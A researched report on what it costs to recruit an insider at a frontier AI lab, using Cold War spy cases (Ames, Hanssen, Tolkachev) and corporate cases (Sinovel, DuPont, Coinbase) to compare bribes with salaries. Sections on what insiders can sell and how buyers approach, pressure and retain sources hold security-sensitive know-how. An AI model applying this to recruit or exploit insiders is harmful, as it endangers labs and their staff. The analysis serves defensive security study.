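# The price of recruiting an insider at an AI lab compared with staff pay

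## What an insider can sell, and what "price" means

States, commercial rivals and criminal groups have long paid insiders to pass on secrets or let someone else in. An insider is anyone with authorised access to a company's systems, premises or knowledge, including contractors and suppliers' staff as well as employees. Frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), hold secrets that all of these buyers would want. The labs also pay many of their staff extremely well. Whether high pay makes an employee more expensive to corrupt depends partly on what the buyer wants the insider to do and partly on what "price" means.

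### What there is to sell

The most obvious thing an insider can sell is a set of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. In a study of how labs might protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) attributes their value to the computing power, data and years of algorithmic work that go into them. Reported training costs were $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which the weights may reveal. But weights run to terabytes, and most people who work with a model never need to read the whole file, so a lab can restrict copying and watch for it. An insider who sells weights has to make one large, conspicuous copy, after which the buyer may have no further use for the insider.

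Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design knowledge that make AI models better or cheaper to train. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that such improvements halved the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A stolen insight can improve every model the buyer trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights give the buyer a single model, though one that is ready to use. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to make it more helpful. A thief who had obtained this method before its publication would have gained a lasting advantage in building models. But a training method is worth little to a group without chips, data and engineers, unless the group can resell it, and some insights stop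 being an advantage within weeks because other labs find them independently.

An insight can be much safer for the seller to pass on than a file. Some insights are a few lines of pseudocode or a description short enough to memorise. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought that even transformative ones could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party, which no network monitor would record. Other insights are far larger. A complete training pipeline may take tens of thousands of lines of code, so someone selling it would have to copy files. Employees also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, sometimes without realising that it is proprietary, so a rival may get it by hiring them, while a foreign intelligence service would have to buy it.

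The value of credentials (passwords, encryption keys, access tokens) depends on what they give access to and how long they work. The buyer then carries out the theft, although the logs may still show the insider's account.

An insider can also sell a single act, such as connecting a device to a computer. RAND cites a cable, sold for $180, that can give an outsider full remote control of a machine. It also cites a Yahoo News report that a mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device as part of the Stuxnet operation against Iran's nuclear programme. Such an act takes moments, and the insider may not know what it accomplishes. They may ask for very little because the favour looks small.

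At the other extreme, an insider can sell a continuing flow of information. In a field where knowledge dates quickly, a source who stays in place and keeps reporting can be worth more than one who hands over a single file, but each delivery is another chance of arrest. *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) covers 209 Americans who committed espionage-related offences, using a database from the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre. The share who spied for five years or more fell from 37 percent of those who began before 1980 to 18 percent of those who began in 1990 or later. Some of that fall may be an illusion, since successful spies who started recently may not have been discovered yet.

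### Four figures that pass for the price

The "price" of an insider may mean any of four amounts: the secret's value to the buyer, the opening sum offered or asked, the sum paid, or the insider's reservation price, which is the smallest payment for which they would agree to act. The sum paid is usually the only one reported in court or in newspapers. High staff pay could plausibly raise the reservation price, but it doesn't change the secret's value.

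One Cold War case shows how far apart these figures can be. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Moscow radar institute, offered Soviet military secrets to the CIA in 1977. *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003) draws on the CIA's own files, so its figures come from the buyer rather than from an accuser's estimate. American military officials said the material had saved them up to five years of research and development. Tolkachev first asked for a sum in six figures, then explained that he had meant six zeroes. He had heard on the radio that an earlier defection would cost the Soviet Union $3 billion in new equipment for one aircraft, and reasoned that several million dollars was a fair share. He was trying to price the secret by its value to the buyer, but the CIA did not accept the argument. In December 1979 it gave him more than 100,000 rubles, and by May 1980 the two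 sides had agreed on an annual salary equal to the US President's for 1979, with increases in later years. The CIA kept most of the salary in escrow for him to collect if he left for America, but he never did. The Soviet authorities arrested him in 1985 and executed him the following year.

Tolkachev's reservation price for the first deliveries was close to nothing. He gave the CIA pages of detailed intelligence before it paid him anything. When the 100,000 rubles arrived, about 24 years of his normal salary, he said that he did not need the money and would store it; he wanted proof that the Americans valued his work. Yet he also wrote that no sum would have persuaded him to approach the Chinese embassy. A reservation price therefore depends on the act and on who the person believes the buyer to be, as well as on the person, and the same person's price can range from near zero to unlimited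 depending on the buyer.

A little notation makes the relation between the figures plain. Let V be the secret's value to the buyer, C the buyer's costs apart from the payment, and R the insider's reservation price. A deal is possible only if

R ≤ V − C

and the agreed sum can then fall anywhere between R and V − C. Take invented numbers: a secret worth $100 million, costs of $10 million and an insider who would act for $50,000. The bargain might close at $60,000 or at $60 million, depending on what each side knows and how well it haggles. A recorded payment is therefore weak evidence of what a secret is worth. It says more about the reservation price, on which the agreed sum sets a ceiling. Even V overstates what a sensible buyer would pay if there is a cheaper way in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give market prices of $10,000 to $2.5 million for a single "zero-day", a software flaw that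 the vendor does not yet know about, although a real intrusion usually needs several techniques in sequence.

The sum paid is also a misleading measure of price because many spies are never paid. Among the offenders since 1990 for whom Herbig had payment data, 68 percent received nothing. Across the whole period since 1947, about half of the unpaid were caught before they could deliver, and another quarter acted from ideology or loyalty to another country and sought no money. The unpaid therefore include some people who wanted a great deal of money, so a payment of zero does not show that a spy would have worked for free.

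### What the buyer spends besides the payment

C in the formula can be larger than the payment. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment*, Burkett's article in the CIA's journal, describes a cycle in which officers identify, assess and cultivate a person before proposing anything, then train and meet the source until another officer takes over or the relationship ends. The agency pays for salaries, travel and false identities throughout, even for candidates who never become sources.

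Tolkachev took the CIA a great deal of time and effort, even though he volunteered. He made seven approaches over fourteen months before an officer answered him. The CIA hesitated because the KGB, the Soviet security service, habitually sent false volunteers to expose American officers, and headquarters feared losing more of its people in Moscow. The first meeting took place on New Year's Day 1979, almost two years after his first note. Royden records more than twenty further meetings over five years, with long journeys across the city beforehand to check for surveillance, several officers briefed so that one could get away unwatched, and purpose-built miniature cameras that often failed.

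A large state spreads such costs over many operations. RAND observes that, for attacks in general, a service with existing infrastructure can mount another attack for far less than the full cost of developing the capability. This is one reason RAND's scale of attackers counts staff, time and infrastructure as well as budget. A criminal group or a rival company has fewer resources, and it also risks prosecution if the person it approaches goes to the police. Such refusals rarely become public, so documented payments understate the cost of obtaining one willing insider.

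### Volunteers, recruits and their motives

A volunteer offers secrets unasked, while a recruit is first approached by the buyer or someone acting for the buyer. A volunteer saves the buyer the search, but the buyer may suspect the volunteer of being a plant. A volunteer has also already decided that some deal would be acceptable, whereas a recruiter must find someone with a low enough reservation price or work to lower it. In Herbig's data, 59 percent of the offenders since 1990 were volunteers. Of the 27 recruits, foreign intelligence services brought in 16, friends 8 and relatives 3. A lab that counted only hostile approaches would therefore miss much of the danger, because volunteers act without being approached.

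The usual list of reasons for spying is money, ideology, coercion (or compromise) and ego, abbreviated as MICE. Charney and Irvin (2016), in *The Psychology of Espionage*, trace it in print to a 1988 memoir by Stanislav Levchenko, a KGB major who had defected to the United States. Money covers greed but also needs such as a relative's medical bills. Ideology is a shared set of beliefs about how the world is or ought to be. Coercion works through fear of exposure or punishment, and coerced sources tend to do the minimum and look for a way out. Levchenko used "ego" to mean an appetite for challenge and adventure, though later writers extended it to include vanity and resentment.

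Charney and Irvin think the list is of limited use for predicting who will spy, because it rests on common sense rather than research and its categories are so broad that an investigator can fit almost any case into one of them. Defense Department researchers who examined actual cases in 1992 kept money, ideology and coercion but replaced ego with three narrower motives: disgruntlement or revenge, the wish to please someone, and thrills or self-importance. Disgruntlement is particularly relevant to pay because inadequate pay is a common complaint. The grievance need only seem real to the person who holds it, so an engineer with a very large salary can still resent a colleague who earns more.

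Most cases on the list mix motives, though, which is its main weakness. Michael Walker, a US Navy seaman in his father's spy ring, testified that he had spied both for the money and to please his father. Tolkachev bargained over his salary, but he also called himself a dissident at heart and told a case officer how brutally the Soviet state had treated his wife's parents. Burkett makes the same point about the CIA officer Aldrich Ames, who said he had aimed to make a single sale to avoid bankruptcy but went on to betray far more than that required.

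Mixed motives also make the statistics hard to interpret. Herbig counts money as a motive for 45 percent of those who began spying in the 1980s and 28 percent of those who began later. Burkett cites an earlier study by Herbig in which 74 percent of the spies exposed in the 1980s said they spied for money. The two studies group the spies differently, but much of the gap probably comes from how coders classified spies with several motives. Practitioners' views of money have also varied. The Office of Strategic Services, the CIA's wartime predecessor, told its recruiters in capital letters not to try to buy people, while Burkett writes that money is the first motive a modern case officer thinks of.

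### Two views of high pay

On one view, high pay makes insiders expensive to recruit. An employee who is dismissed loses future salary and unvested equity, which is promised shares that employees forfeit if they leave or are dismissed before a set date. A bribe has to cover that loss, weighted by the chance of getting caught, and also make up for the risk of prison. An offer that would tempt a junior civil servant should then not tempt a well-paid AI researcher, and some buyers could not afford the researcher at all.

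The opposing view is that people who betray an employer seldom do it for a sum that higher pay could beat. Much of the argument comes from RAND, which describes methods that do not require the buyer to match what the employee would lose. Buyers can hide who they are and what they want, and pose as allies in a cause the employee already supports, such as making the company more open or slowing AI progress. They can use a small favour to blackmail the employee. A state can also train its own people and help them win jobs at the lab, in which case the lab is paying someone who was never loyal to it.

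If high pay protects against betrayal, bribes should rise with the recipients' lawful income, well-paid staff should be rare among those who offend for money, and raising pay should reduce bribe-taking. If it does not, payments should bear little relation to salaries, and serious betrayals should occur among people who had a great deal to lose and received little or nothing in return. Both views could be right about different people, since a high salary might deter those who would sell for money but not others. The value of high pay as a defence would then depend on how many potential betrayers are motivated by money.

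## What intelligence services paid Ames, Hanssen and other spies

Soviet and Russian intelligence services paid the CIA officer Aldrich Ames about $2.5 million and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen about $600,000. Both men volunteered, and the KGB made each a first payment of $50,000 in 1985. At the start of the 1990s both were at GS-14, the second-highest grade on the main US civil service pay scale. Their finances are unusually well documented because American investigators obtained letters and accounts that the KGB wrote. Most American spies whose payments are on record got far less, and more than half got nothing.

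### Ames

Ames based his first price on his debts. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *An Assessment of the Aldrich H. Ames Espionage Case* (1994), he owed his former wife $12,600 in instalments after their divorce and had agreed to pay off $33,350 in credit card and other bills, a total of $45,950. On 16 April 1985 he walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and left an envelope for the senior KGB officer there, asking for $50,000. In return he described two or three Soviets who had offered to work for the CIA. Ames thought he was telling the KGB nothing new, because the CIA already believed that the KGB controlled these people. The KGB agreed to his price, and an intermediary gave him the $50,000 in cash on 17 May.

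Ames said he had meant to stop there. Four weeks later, on 13 June, he gave the same intermediary documents identifying more than ten of the most important Soviet sources then working for the CIA and the FBI. CIA officials testified that they knew of no larger delivery of sensitive material to the KGB at a single meeting. Nobody had asked him for the documents or promised him anything more for them. Ames later found his behaviour hard to explain, but said he was convinced that he could now have as much money as he would ever need, and that he wanted to remove the Soviet agents best placed to tell the CIA about him. The Soviet authorities executed several of the sources lost in this period. The committee called the outcome "a virtual collapse of the CIA's Soviet operations".

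The KGB thus paid $50,000 for almost nothing and then received the most valuable delivery of the case before paying for it. An insider's reservation price for a first act may be of very little use in predicting the price of a second. Ames felt that he had crossed a line and could never step back, so refusing to go further would no longer have made him safe. He also said that he might never have begun if he had known that the CIA would polygraph him the following year. A higher chance of getting caught might have deterred him more than a higher salary.

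The KGB usually paid Ames between $20,000 and $50,000 in cash at a time, first at lunches in Washington and then at meetings in Rome, where the CIA posted him from 1986 to 1989. Late in 1985 the KGB promised him another $2 million, which it would hold for him. He had not asked for this, but he said that the promise "sealed his cooperation".

In mid-1989, shortly before Ames moved from Rome back to Washington, the KGB gave him a statement of account showing that it had paid him about $1.8 million and was holding another $900,000 in Moscow. An accompanying letter offered $300,000 more at two meetings before he left. CIA officials later guessed that the KGB wanted to keep him motivated after the move. Ames confirmed the first two figures in the statement of facts that accompanied his guilty plea in April 1994.

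The total of $2.5 million is less certain. The committee wrote only that Ames "may have received" about that much, based on searches after his arrest, but the Associated Press reported in its obituary, *CIA turncoat Aldrich Ames, who sold U.S. secrets to the Soviets* (2026), that he admitted the sum. At their last meeting, in Bogotá in November 1993, his handlers told him they were holding $1.9 million for him, which he never collected. The FBI arrested him three months later. He signed over the proceeds of his spying to the US government and died in prison in January 2026.

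His CIA salary was less than $70,000 a year, and his take-home pay from April 1985 to November 1993 came to $336,164. Compared with the $2.5 million, that gives:

- $2,500,000 ÷ $70,000 ≈ 36 years of gross salary
- $2,500,000 ÷ $336,164 ≈ 7.4 times his take-home pay for nearly the whole period
- $2,500,000 ÷ 8.75 years ≈ $286,000 a year, or about four times his gross salary

The first $50,000 was less than one year of Ames's salary at the same rate. An employer who estimated the price of corrupting him from the final total would have put it about fifty times too high.

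Inflation makes the old figures look smaller than they were. US consumer prices in 2026 are roughly 3.1 times their level in 1985, 2.7 times their level in 1989 and 2.3 times their level in 1993. With average multipliers of 2.8 for the $1.8 million that Ames had received by 1989 and 2.4 for the remaining $700,000, his total in 2026 dollars is

$1.8m × 2.8 + $0.7m × 2.4 ≈ $6.7m

and his first payment comes to about $155,000.

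### Hanssen

Hanssen spied in 1979–81, when he worked for Soviet military intelligence, and again in 1985–91 and 1999–2001, according to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003). The figures for the two later periods come from *Affidavit in Support of Criminal Complaint, Arrest Warrant and Search Warrants*, which the FBI agent Stefan Pluta swore two days before Hanssen's arrest in February 2001. The affidavit is an accusation, but Pluta's evidence included the KGB's own operational files, and Hanssen pleaded guilty to espionage that July.

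In October 1985 Hanssen wrote anonymously to a KGB officer in Washington and asked for $100,000. The letter disclosed a secret method of collecting intelligence and named three KGB officers whom the Americans had recruited. A package of classified documents followed eleven days later, and the KGB paid him only after that. It left $50,000. He thanked the KGB and did not press for the rest. He wrote that he had little use for more than $100,000, because he could not easily spend, store or invest it without banks suspecting drug money, and he suggested diamonds instead.

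Pluta describes 23 cash payments that reached Hanssen between 1985 and 1999, ranging from $10,000 to $55,000. They add up to $587,000. The KGB also gave him three diamonds, but he returned two of them for cash. With the third, his total is

$587,000 + $17,748 = $604,748

which agrees with the "over $600,000" in the affidavit. Converted year by year, it comes to about $1.6 million in 2026 dollars. The sum leaves out anything he received before 1985.

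The payments to Hanssen bore little relation to what he delivered. In September 1989 he handed over part of a document about an American technical operation, betraying what Pluta calls a program of "enormous value, expense, and importance". He received $30,000 in exchange, the same amount as in the previous package. In May 1989 he had told the KGB that the FBI was investigating the diplomat Felix Bloch, which wrecked the investigation. The KGB's package that time contained a promise to pay later but no money. In all, he supplied more than 6,000 pages and received roughly $100 a page, not counting 26 computer disks. In April 1989 the KGB valued the case enough to decorate several of the officers who worked on it.

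The affidavit does not list Hanssen's salary. He was a GS-14, like Ames, until about the end of 1991. If he also earned close to $70,000, the cash and diamonds were worth a little under nine years' pay.

### Why "$1.4 million" is wrong

Many accounts of the case give a much larger sum. CBS News' *Robert Hanssen, former FBI agent convicted of spying for Russia*, a report of his death in prison, gives a figure of more than $1.4 million in "cash, diamonds and foreign bank deposits". That total includes $800,000 that he never had.

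In 1999 the SVR, which had taken over the KGB's foreign work after the Soviet collapse, told Hanssen that the sum set aside for him had risen to about $800,000. Pluta records three deposits in a Moscow bank, of $100,000 in 1987 and $50,000 in each of the next two years. The KGB had told Hanssen that the first would earn 6 to 7 percent interest. At that rate, all three together would have grown to between $386,000 and $429,000 by October 1999. That leaves about half of the $800,000 unexplained. There may have been other deposits that the FBI did not learn about, or the SVR may have exaggerated the figure to encourage him.

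Hanssen doubted that the account existed, telling the SVR in 2000 that nobody had really put the money away for him "except in some vague accounting sense". In a later letter he remarked that his own side did the same, and he was in a position to know, having spent most of his career in counterintelligence. Such balances, including Ames's $1.9 million in Moscow, should be listed separately from money a spy could spend.

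### Walker, Orr and the range of payments

Herbig counts John Walker, a US Navy radioman, among only four Americans in the Defense Department's database who received $1 million or more for spying. The others are Ames; Larry Wu-Tai Chin, a CIA translator who spied for China; and Clyde Conrad, an army sergeant who sold NATO war plans to Hungary. Walker betrayed the Navy's cipher secrets for about two decades before his arrest in 1985. The $1 million is a lower limit and averages about $50,000 a year, so unless his true total was far higher, he earned much less per year of spying than Ames did.

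Brian Orr's payment was near the low end of the scale. He was a civilian computer engineer at a US Air Force research laboratory, with Top Secret clearances for work on the network that controls military satellites. When the Air Force withdrew his access in 2011, he retired and took with him technical data that could have helped someone disrupt or destroy the network. He then sold two thumb drives of data for $5,000 to an undercover FBI agent he believed represented China. Orr pleaded guilty in 2014 to keeping stolen government property, and the court sentenced him to 37 months in prison and a $10,000 fine. Because the FBI was the buyer, the price doesn't show what China would have paid. It does show that Orr's minimum price was at most $5,000, which is very low for someone with his skills.

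Jeffrey Charlton, a Lockheed engineer, retired in 1989, unhappy with the terms, and kept documents on the Navy's stealth and anti-submarine programs. He later offered them to the FBI for $100,000 and got two years in prison and a $50,000 fine.

The table compares these cases with Tolkachev's. Salary multiples use gross pay, and a dash means there is no sound basis for a figure.

| Spy | Years active | Received | Promised, never collected | Received, in 2026 dollars | Multiple of annual salary |
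|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 1985–94 | about $2.5m (admitted) | $1.9m | about $6.7m | about 36 |
| Hanssen | 1985–91, 1999–2001 | about $605,000 (FBI affidavit) | about $800,000 | about $1.6m | about 9, on an estimated salary |
| Walker | about 20 years, to 1985 | at least $1m | – | at least $3m | – |
| Orr | one sale, after 2011 | $5,000 (from the FBI) | – | about $7,000 | less than 0.1 |
| Tolkachev | 1979–85 | over 100,000 rubles by the end of 1979 | most of an annual salary equal to the US President's | – | about 24, for the first 100,000 rubles |

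Salary does not explain why some spies were paid much more than others. Ames and Hanssen were on the same grade, sold secrets to the same service, betrayed some of the same people and each received $50,000 at first, but Ames ended up with four times as much. One likely reason is that he was more willing to take money. He met his handlers in person, opened Swiss accounts and kept asking for cash, while Hanssen refused to meet them and once called a $40,000 payment "too generous".

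### What 172 spies received

Spying usually pays far less than it did in a handful of famous cases. Herbig's database has payment information for 172 of its 209 offenders, grouped here by when they began spying.

| Payment | 1947–79 | 1980–89 | 1990–2015 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19 (35%) | 41 (60%) | 34 (68%) | 94 (55%) |
| $50–$999 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 10 (6%) |
| $1,000–$9,999 | 7 | 7 | 4 | 18 (10%) |
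| $10,000–$99,999 | 15 | 8 | 9 | 32 (19%) |
| $100,000–$999,999 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 14 (8%) |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 (2%) |
| Number with known payment | 54 | 68 | 50 | 172 |

Only 18 of the 172, about one in ten, received $100,000 or more. Among the 78 who were paid anything, the median total for a whole career of spying was between $10,000 and $100,000.

Of the 94 who were unpaid, 46 were caught before they could deliver anything, and 24 acted from ideology or loyalty, as Ana Montes did when she spied for Cuba from inside US defence intelligence. Of the 126 spies who did deliver something, 78 (62 percent) were paid, though usually a modest amount.

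Interception explains much of the change over time. Among offenders who began before 1980, the authorities stopped 9 percent before they passed any information. The share rose to 39 percent for those who began in the 1980s, then fell to 28 percent for those who began later. Herbig attributes the jump in the 1980s to young enlisted volunteers who tried to make some money and mostly failed. Undercover agents posing as buyers caught some of the later offenders, including Orr. The chance that a buyer is from the FBI lowers the value of any offer to a seller.

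The growing share of unpaid offenders also reflects a change in who counts as a spy. Classic espionage, meaning passing protected national security information to a foreign government, accounts for about 95 percent of the two earlier groups but only 78 percent of the latest. The rest of the latest group includes leakers, people who broke export controls and unregistered agents of foreign governments. Many of them had nothing to sell to an intelligence service, and a leaker who goes to a journalist does not normally expect a fee. The figures therefore do not show that intelligence services now pay much less for classified documents, but large payments have been rare since 1990. Three people received between $100,000 and $1 million, and nobody is known to have received more.

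A more serious limitation is that the database holds only people who came to the authorities' attention. Undetected spies may have earned more, because a service has reason to reward a source who keeps supplying information. The bias could also run the other way, because conspicuous spending attracts investigators and may make highly paid spies more likely to appear in the data.

The database also cannot show whether well-paid people cost more to bribe. Nearly everyone in it was a soldier, civil servant or contractor, and their salaries differed by a factor of perhaps five or ten. Their payments for spying ranged from $50 to more than $1 million, a factor of over 20,000, so salary can explain only a small part of the variation. But almost nobody in the data earned close to what a senior AI researcher earns, and the pattern might be different among people who did.

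### Why services pay less than secrets are worth

In most of these cases, the agreed payment was close to the insider's reservation price, R, and far below the buyer's limit, V − C, because insiders start with a weak bargaining position that then gets worse.

A spy usually has only one buyer, because each further approach adds a risk of arrest. Ames could hardly have asked the Chinese embassy to beat the KGB's offer. In the early Cold War, 83 percent of the secrets that Americans passed or tried to pass were meant for the Soviet Union and its allies. Sellers have since approached a wider range of countries. Herbig counts 15 attempts or deliveries to China since 1990, 9 to the Soviet Union or Russia, 7 to Cuba, and one or two each to many other countries, some of which turned the offer down. An insider at an AI lab might also be able to sell to companies and criminal groups, but few would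 dare to play one buyer off against another.

The seller also has to hand over secrets before being paid. A service that fears the seller is a plant wants proof, and the only convincing proof is a real secret, which the service then has for free. Hanssen named three American sources and sent a package of documents before he received any money. He told the KGB that he had run this risk so that it would take his offer seriously. The KGB could then decide what the material had been worth, and it paid half of what he had asked.

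After the first delivery, most sellers cannot leave safely because the service holds evidence that would send them to prison. The service need not threaten to use it, since the source already knows. Hanssen's anonymity partly protected him from exposure. He never told the KGB his name, rejected its plans for meetings abroad, and wrote in 1987 that he would work on his own terms or not at all. He stopped in 1991 and stayed away for most of the decade. Yet his independence did not bring him more money, so the threat of exposure cannot fully explain low payments.

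Paying in instalments gives a service further control, because a source who might retire on a lump sum has to keep bringing documents to collect $30,000 at each exchange. Ames came to depend on the cash. Between 1985 and 1993 he spent at least $1.4 million, four times his take-home pay. In June 1992 he wrote to his handlers that his most immediate need was money, because he had to sell investments to cover current expenses. In May 1993 he sent an urgent request for more, and a package arrived four days later.

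Money held for a spy in Moscow rewards him for staying, as unvested equity does for an AI researcher, and it costs the service less than paying him directly. The service pays nothing until the source defects or retires abroad, and most sources never do. An employee can enforce a share agreement in court, but Ames and Hanssen had only their handlers' word. Neither received any of the money held for them, and Tolkachev never collected his escrow from the CIA.

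Spies also have difficulty spending the money without attracting suspicion. Ames bought a house in Arlington for $540,000 in cash in 1989 and told people that his wife's family in Colombia had paid. That November, a colleague who knew the family was not rich reported him to the CIA's counterintelligence staff. An investigator found the purchase but no mortgage, and the Treasury Department supplied records of three suspicious cash transactions. The inquiry then stalled when the investigator left for a two-month training course, and Ames was not arrested until more than four years after the colleague's report. Unexplained wealth can also have an innocent source. The same investigator had spent a year on another employee who was living beyond his salary and turned out to have married into a real inheritance. Still, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Ames's sudden affluence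 eventually made him the focus of the search.

The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found no ostentatious spending by Hanssen, and the FBI never asked him to fill in a financial disclosure form in 25 years. But his caution limited what he could do with the money. He asked the KGB to set up a Swiss account, and it refused. When the SVR sent him $50,000 in 1999, it reminded him that he would have to find a safe explanation for the money himself. He raised the idea of a Swiss account again in 2000, and the SVR replied that it could no longer hide the origin of such a transfer. Above a certain amount, then, the danger of extra cash outweighs its benefit to a spy, and a sensible source stops asking for it.

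That limit depends on how the source already lives. A new Jaguar looks suspicious on a GS-14's salary, but not when the buyer is an engineer who has just sold several million dollars' worth of company shares. High pay at AI labs may therefore make a large bribe easier to hide, even if it also makes a small one less tempting. None of the cases described here tests this, because all the sellers had ordinary salaries.

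### The $7 million file

The FBI reportedly paid about $7 million (about $13 million in 2026 dollars) for the KGB file that exposed Hanssen. That was more than eleven times what the KGB and the SVR had given him in cash and diamonds.

The FBI badly needed the evidence it eventually bought against Hanssen. American counterintelligence had known since the mid-1980s that it was losing its Soviet sources, but as late as 1989 investigators could not agree whether the cause was a human spy or a technical breach. In 1987 the CIA and the FBI began trying to recruit Soviet officers who could explain the losses. They accepted from the start that such information might be expensive, but the effort had produced little by the time Ames was arrested. The FBI then spent years investigating an innocent CIA employee. The evidence it finally obtained included a recorded telephone call and a plastic bag with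 two of Hanssen's fingerprints on it. The FBI could check both against the suspect, which removed most of the doubt about whether the evidence was genuine.

The sale also differed from Hanssen's because the seller of a complete file needs to make only one bargain and can hold back the decisive part until the buyer pays. The buyer wants nothing further, so it has no reason to spread out the payments. If the seller then settles in the buyer's country, they no longer have an employer who might notice a new house. Such a seller avoids most of the weaknesses that kept Hanssen's price down, so the price rises from R towards V − C.

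An insider at an AI lab could be in either position. Someone who copied a set of model weights and left the country would resemble the seller of the file, and would have good reason to demand a lump sum large enough to replace a career's earnings. An employee who stayed at work and passed on algorithmic insights month after month would be closer to Ames or Hanssen. The lab might lose as much to the second person as to the first, and the buyer might pay that person a few tens of thousands of dollars at a time.

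## What companies and criminals paid corporate insiders

Corporate insiders have usually sold secrets and access for a very small fraction of their employers' losses from the theft. Where both figures are known, the insider received or was due to receive between 0.2 and 11 percent of the victim's loss. Peter Williams, the best-paid of these insiders, managed a company that makes hacking tools for the US government and its allies. His employer paid him more than $2.25 million during the years he stole from it, and the Russian broker who bought the stolen tools paid him about $1.3 million.

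These cases provide two things missing from the records of Cold War spies. Some companies have estimated the damage in dollars, which intelligence agencies seldom do, and Williams earned far more than any civil servant.

### A job as the payment

A company that wants a rival's technology can offer a job to someone who knows it. The salary looks lawful, and the company pays it over several years. The new employee can also explain any stolen files and adapt them to the company's products.

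Sinovel Wind Group, a Chinese wind turbine maker, used a job offer to get software that regulates the flow of electricity from turbines to the grid from its American supplier, AMSC. Sinovel had contracts for more than $800 million of AMSC's products and services when the theft took place in March 2011, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. Sinovel offered Dejan Karabasevic, an engineer at AMSC's Austrian subsidiary, a six-year contract worth $1.7 million only days before he downloaded the code, according to court documents cited by Fox Business. His lawyer said he had been "unhappy" in his job and had quit that month, Power Magazine reported.

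The contract was worth about $283,000 a year. Part of the $1.7 million total would have paid for ordinary engineering work, so the full amount overstates the bribe. Karabasevic could not have collected much of it, because an Austrian court sentenced him to three years in prison later in 2011 and ordered him to pay AMSC $270,000.

AMSC's market value fell from about $1.6 billion to about $200 million, and the company cut nearly 700 jobs, more than half its workforce. A U.S. court convicted Sinovel in 2018. The judge found that AMSC had lost more than $550 million and fined Sinovel $1.5 million, the legal maximum, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Court Imposes Maximum Fine on Sinovel Wind Group*. Sinovel also agreed to pay AMSC $57.5 million in a settlement. The promised salary was about 0.3 percent of AMSC's loss. The salary, fine and settlement together came to about $61 million,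 or about a ninth of the loss.

AMSC's losses may have been much greater than Sinovel's gains, because AMSC lost a very large customer. But Sinovel could fit AMSC's technology to its turbines without paying for it, and even a modest saving on an $800 million relationship would have been many times Karabasevic's salary.

In the DuPont case, the buyer got the insiders' knowledge through a middleman. DuPont had spent decades refining its process for making titanium dioxide, the white pigment in paint and paper. Walter Liew, a consultant in California, recruited former DuPont engineers and used their knowledge to win contracts from Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company that wanted to build its own plants. A jury convicted Liew of economic espionage in 2014. The court sentenced him to 15 years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $27.8 million, which federal prosecutors described as illegal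 profits. Robert Maegerle, one of the engineers, was sentenced to two and a half years.

The $27.8 million measures Liew's business and gives little indication of what the engineers earned. Maegerle had left DuPont in 1991, long before he worked for Liew, so he had no DuPont salary to lose. Raising the pay of current staff does not deter people who have already left, whose knowledge may stay valuable for years in a slow-moving industry such as pigments.

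The clearest example of buyers setting the price as a multiple of pay is the recruitment of South Korean chip engineers. Korean newspapers have reported for years that Chinese chipmakers offer engineers three to five times what they earn at Samsung or SK Hynix. In 2023 South Korean prosecutors charged a former executive of both companies with stealing the plans of a Samsung chip plant in order to build a copy in China. They alleged that he had hired about 200 people from the two companies, and they put Samsung's loss at 300 billion won (about $230 million) or more. He denied the charges.

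Most engineers who accept such an offer have done nothing illegal. They take skills and general experience with them, which any employer may pay for, and a court has to decide whether they also took secrets. The higher salary pays for lawful work and, in some cases, stolen information, and nobody outside the deal can say how much of it is a bribe. Because the offer is a multiple of current pay, this kind of recruitment becomes more expensive when the current employer pays more. An engineer on $100,000 who triples their salary for five years gains $1 million, and one on $500,000 gains $5 million.

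### Access sold to criminals

Criminal groups have paid much smaller sums for access, mostly to people with much smaller salaries. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase announced that criminals had bribed overseas customer-support agents to steal account data. The criminals used the data to impersonate Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase, which refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction (*Protecting Our Customers*, 2025).

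Most of the detail about the bribes comes from a class-action complaint against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm that employed the agents in Indore, India. The plaintiffs allege that the criminals paid $200 for each photograph of customer data, as Weiss (2025) reported in *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers*. One agent allegedly took up to 200 photographs a day and stored data on more than 10,000 customers on her phone. The plaintiffs also allege that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues, and that team leaders took part. TaskUs says the allegations have no merit and that it found only two employees who had stolen customer data.

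The plaintiffs estimate that the bribes totaled at least $500,000, which they say equals the annual salaries of more than 100 employees in India, according to a summary published by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC. Those salaries would average less than $5,000, so an agent would have earned more than two weeks' pay for a single photograph.

The alleged figures are hard to reconcile. At $200 each, $500,000 would buy 2,500 photographs, but one phone allegedly held data on four times as many customers. Perhaps many photographs showed more than one customer, the criminals did not pay for all of them, or the bribes totaled far more than $500,000. The amount each person received is even less certain. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025, some of whom may have done nothing wrong. An equal share of $500,000 would have ranged from about $2,200, or roughly five months' pay, if all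 226 took part, to about fifty years' pay if only two did.

Coinbase first expected the theft to cost it between $180 million and $400 million (Fortune, 2025). The company's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million in related expenses for that quarter. Bribes of $500,000 would be about 0.16 percent of that amount, or about $7 for each of the more than 69,000 customers Coinbase said the theft affected.

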